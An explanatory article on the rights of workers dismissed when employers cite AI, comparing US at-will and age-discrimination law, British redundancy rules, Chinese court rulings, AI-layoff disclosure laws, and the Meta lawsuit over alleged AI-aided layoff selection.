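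Evidence about small companies is scarce. Goldman found that the growth in AI use had slowed among workplaces with fewer than 10 employees, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported little change in their hiring or job openings in October. A small company might also get its cheaper software without hiring a developer, since an office manager who understands the stockroom could ask Claude to build the system. That would benefit the company and its customers, but it wouldn't help a lead developer looking for work.

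## What rights workers have when AI is given as the reason

The two workers' rights depend heavily on the country, which the Reddit account doesn't name. In most of the United States, a small company could lawfully dismiss both without notice or severance pay. In Great Britain, it would owe two long-serving employees notice, redundancy pay and a real chance to argue against the decision. In China, the dismissals would probably be unlawful if AI were the only reason.

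### United States

Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. No federal law forbids replacing a person with software. The main exceptions are workers whose contract or union agreement limits dismissal, and those in Montana, where an employer generally needs good cause after a probation period. For everyone else, twenty years of service gives no more protection than one year. Federal law doesn't require severance pay, so a company that pays three months' salary usually does so by choice or because it wants something in return.

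The WARN Act, the federal law on advance notice of mass layoffs, wouldn't normally cover two dismissals. According to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, it applies to employers with 100 or more employees and requires 60 days' notice of layoffs that affect at least 50 workers at a single location. Two dismissals could count only as part of a larger cut, since employers generally have to add together layoffs at one site within 90 days.

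Discrimination law is more promising, because long-serving employees are often 40 or older. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over at companies with 20 or more employees. But the worker has to prove that they would have kept the job if not for their age, and an employer may lawfully dismiss people for being expensive. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a decision based on years of service isn't necessarily based on age, even though the two usually rise together. A manager who tells a 55-year-old developer that Claude costs less has therefore given a lawful reason.

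Falsely blaming AI for a dismissal doesn't by itself break US employment law, but a court may treat the false explanation as evidence that the employer was hiding discrimination. If the company said Claude would do the lead developer's job but hired a 28-year-old to do it two months later, the job advertisement would be valuable evidence.

Employers often offer severance pay in exchange for a promise not to sue. Under the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, a worker aged 40 or over must normally have at least 21 days to consider giving up age discrimination claims, and seven days after signing to change their mind. In a group termination, the minimum rises from 21 days to 45, and the employer must also give the worker a list of the job titles and ages of the people it selected, and the ages of those it kept in the same jobs or unit.

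Two people can form a group. Under the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, a termination program exists when an employer offers two or more employees extra pay or benefits for such a waiver. The offer is usually a standard package, so a company that negotiated separately with each person might not have to give them the longer period.

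Suppose the company had four people in IT, dismissed the two aged 47 and 52, and kept the two aged 29 and 33. The list would show that the company had dismissed everyone over 40. Picking two of the four at random would produce the same result one time in six, so this would be weak evidence of discrimination, but the workers would have it before they signed the waiver. If the company left out the list or allowed only 21 days, the workers could bring an age claim despite the waiver and without returning the severance pay.

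A worker normally has 180 days to file an age-discrimination complaint with the EEOC, or 300 days in states that have their own age-discrimination law and an agency to enforce it. For someone who learned of the dismissal in mid-October 2026, the 180-day period ends in mid-April 2027.

Some states give workers more rights, or may soon. WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a pending New York bill that would give workers time to consider and revoke any severance agreement that releases legal claims. Since 8 November, New York employers have also had new duties concerning employees' access to their personnel records. If those duties cover former employees, a dismissed worker could see the reason the company recorded for the dismissal.

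### Great Britain

Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a dismissal counts as redundancy if its main cause is that the business needs fewer employees to do work of a particular kind, or expects to need fewer. The definition depends on the need for employees, so the amount of work can stay the same. Dismissing a developer because Claude now writes the code is redundancy, and so is dismissing one because the remaining developers can absorb the work or because the company expects Claude to take over next year.

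A company that cut jobs because it lost a client, but blamed Claude, would probably still meet the definition, though a tribunal might then distrust the rest of its evidence. A company that soon hired someone cheaper for the same duties probably wouldn't meet it, because its need for employees hadn't fallen.

A dismissal can be unfair even when the redundancy is genuine. An employee with two years' service can bring a claim for unfair dismissal (from January 2027, six months will be enough). The tribunal won't normally question the decision to buy Claude, but it will consider whether the employer warned the employee, consulted them while the decision could still change, selected people fairly and looked for other work they could do. If the lead developer proposes staying on two days a week to review Claude's code, for example, the employer should consider that seriously.

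Employers must consult employee representatives only when they propose 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days, so these two workers would have individual meetings instead. Small employers get some leeway on procedure but no exemption. An employee who wins may still receive only a few weeks' pay, because the tribunal can reduce compensation if it concludes that proper consultation would have ended in dismissal anyway.

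Statutory redundancy pay doesn't depend on winning a claim. The employer owes half a week's pay for each full year the employee worked while under 22, one week's pay for each full year from 22 to 40, and one and a half weeks' pay for each full year from 41, up to a total of 20 years. A week's pay is capped at £751 for dismissals since April 2026.

Take a lead developer who has just turned 50, has exactly 15 years' service and earns £900 a week. Nine of those years fall after the 41st birthday and six before it:

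**(9 × 1.5 + 6 × 1) × £751 = 19.5 × £751 = £14,644.50**

The developer is also entitled to a week's notice for each year of service, up to 12 weeks. The £751 limit doesn't apply to notice, so the notice is worth another £10,800. That brings the legal minimum to about £25,400, or a little over half a year's salary, whatever reason the company gives for the redundancy.

### China

The best-known Chinese ruling concerns a quality assurance supervisor surnamed Zhou, who joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 at 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). He checked and filtered the output of AI models, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). When AI took over his tasks, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, so the company ended his contract, citing restructuring and a reduced need for staff, and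 offered him 311,695 yuan.

Zhou thought he was owed more and won in arbitration. The company sued in August 2025 and lost in a district court, then lost again in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026. *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan, presumably on top of the company's offer, since the arbitrators had supported Zhou's claim for additional compensation.

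The case depended on a clause of China's Labor Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The court held that such changes are typically events like a relocation or a merger, and that adopting AI wasn't one. The company also hadn't shown that Zhou's contract had become impossible to perform, and its offer of other work with a 40% pay cut wasn't reasonable. According to Caixin Global (2026), the district court had already found that saving money with AI isn't a legal ground for dismissal.

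An arbitration panel in Beijing ruled the same way for a man who collected map data. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) reports that the panel saw the switch to AI as a business choice, not an uncontrollable event, and found that the company had made him bear the cost of its new technology by dismissing him.

These decisions don't ban layoffs linked to AI. The Hangzhou court noted that the company hadn't cited downsizing or operational difficulties, so an employer that had just lost its biggest client would have a better argument. The same law also lists major technological innovation among the grounds for a collective layoff, defined as one affecting at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce, so two people are enough at a company with 20 or fewer employees. The employer would first have to try changing the workers' contracts, then explain its plans to the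 staff or union 30 days ahead and report them to the labor authorities. It would also have to prioritize keeping certain workers, including those on open-ended contracts, which many long-serving employees have.

Chinese employers generally owe one month's pay per year of service for a lawful dismissal of this kind, and twice that for an unlawful one. Someone with 15 years' service on Zhou's salary would receive 375,000 yuan if the dismissal was lawful and 750,000 yuan (about $110,000) if it was not. A worker dismissed unlawfully can also ask for the job back.

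According to Fortune (2026), the Hangzhou court said more broadly that companies can't unilaterally lay off employees or cut their pay because of technological progress. Chinese courts aren't bound by one another's rulings as American courts often are, but publishing a case as a "typical example" is a strong hint to lower courts and employers to follow it.

### Rules on disclosing AI's role

American lawmakers have mostly tried to count AI-related layoffs rather than restrict them. None of the rules in the table gives dismissed workers a right to keep their jobs or receive compensation because AI replaced them.

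| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Employers covered | Would it reveal a two-person layoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's question on layoff notices | In use since March 2025 | At least 50 full-time employees in the state | No, because notices start at 25 job losses at one site |
| California's Senate Bill 951 | Governor signed it on 30 September 2026 | At least 75 employees | No, unless it was part of a mass layoff or the closure or move of a site |
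| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed both houses in June 2026; still awaiting the governor's signature in late August | More than 50 employees | Perhaps, within a company's annual report |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | A Senate bill, not law | Major companies, federal agencies and possibly some private companies | Only if the employer was large enough |

New York employers that tick the automation box on a layoff notice must also name the technology responsible, according to National Law Review, so a notice could in principle name Claude. About a year after the state added the question, no employer had cited AI or automation in a notice, but layoffs as small as this one are below the size threshold for filing one. California's new law also leaves out small layoffs. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that the law requires additional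 disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a layoff, but doesn't change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties.

The AI Labor Information Act would instead require a report every year, whether or not anyone lost a job. The reports would cover AI's effect on hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, the sponsors were urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill, according to the New York State Senate. New York governors often decide as late as December on bills that passed in June.

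Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill in November 2025. It would require quarterly reports on layoffs, hires and jobs left open because of automation, and the Labor Department would publish the results, according to Fox News. The data on jobs left open would be especially useful, since slower hiring doesn't produce layoff notices. The Senate sent the bill to its labor committee the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

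### When AI chooses whom to dismiss

An employer can use AI to choose whom to dismiss even if the AI does none of that person's work. Suppose a company wants to cut one of two IT workers and asks Claude to rank them by the number of requests they closed in a year. One closed 1,000 in 12 months. The other closed 900 in nine months and spent the remaining three on parental leave. She worked faster, at 100 a month against about 83, but she ranks lower. If the company dismisses her because of the ranking and her colleague takes over her requests, she may have a discrimination claim that wouldn't arise merely because Claude took over her job.

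Twenty-six of the roughly 8,000 employees Meta was laying off made a similar allegation in a federal lawsuit in California in July 2026. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026) reports that an internal memo had explained the cuts as a way to make the company more efficient and offset its other investments. The employees claim that Meta scored and ranked them with AI tools that drew on their keystrokes, screen content, emails and AI use, and that people on medical or family leave couldn't earn those scores. The lawsuit isn't about whether AI could do their work.

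The 26 Meta employees suing over layoffs rely partly on disparate impact, the principle that a policy applied equally to everyone can still be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others and isn't necessary for the job. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still bring them, according to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026).

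Meta denies the allegations. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a Meta HR director said in a sworn statement that business leaders chose whom to lay off by criteria such as job level, past performance ratings and skills, and that AI made none of the selection decisions. Judge William Orrick found that the case raised serious questions but refused to pause the layoffs. He wrote that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened", and without evidence to rebut Meta's account, he had to accept it for now.

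The judge's main hesitation concerned four employees on Meta-sponsored work visas, who could have to leave the country if they didn't find a new sponsor within 60 days. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected them. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 24 August he said the group was still unlikely to win an order preserving their jobs, and that arbitration was probably the better place for their claims. In arbitration, they could ask for an independent audit of Meta's decisions.

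Wiessner explains in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that arbitration is confidential, so an employee who uncovers bias in an AI system used to select workers for dismissal can't share the evidence with colleagues. Most US workers have signed an agreement to arbitrate. The poster may have too, which is worth checking before planning a lawsuit.

A small employer couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the AI's supplier. Job applicants accuse Workday's software of screening them out by race, age and disability, and courts have let claims against the company proceed. But Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney whom Giella interviewed, said this doesn't take the employer "off the hook".

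If the poster and the lead developer were the whole IT team, the company had little choice about whom to cut, and a claim like the one from Meta's employees would be hard to make. If it kept other IT workers, how it chose these two would matter. A claim would also depend on the company's size. The federal family leave law covers only employers with at least 50 employees, and the federal laws on disability and sex discrimination cover those with at least 15. California's own discrimination law starts at five employees, and since October 2025 its regulations have expressly covered automated systems that help make employment decisions. A worker at a company with 12 employees could therefore have a claim in California but might have none in a state with weaker laws.
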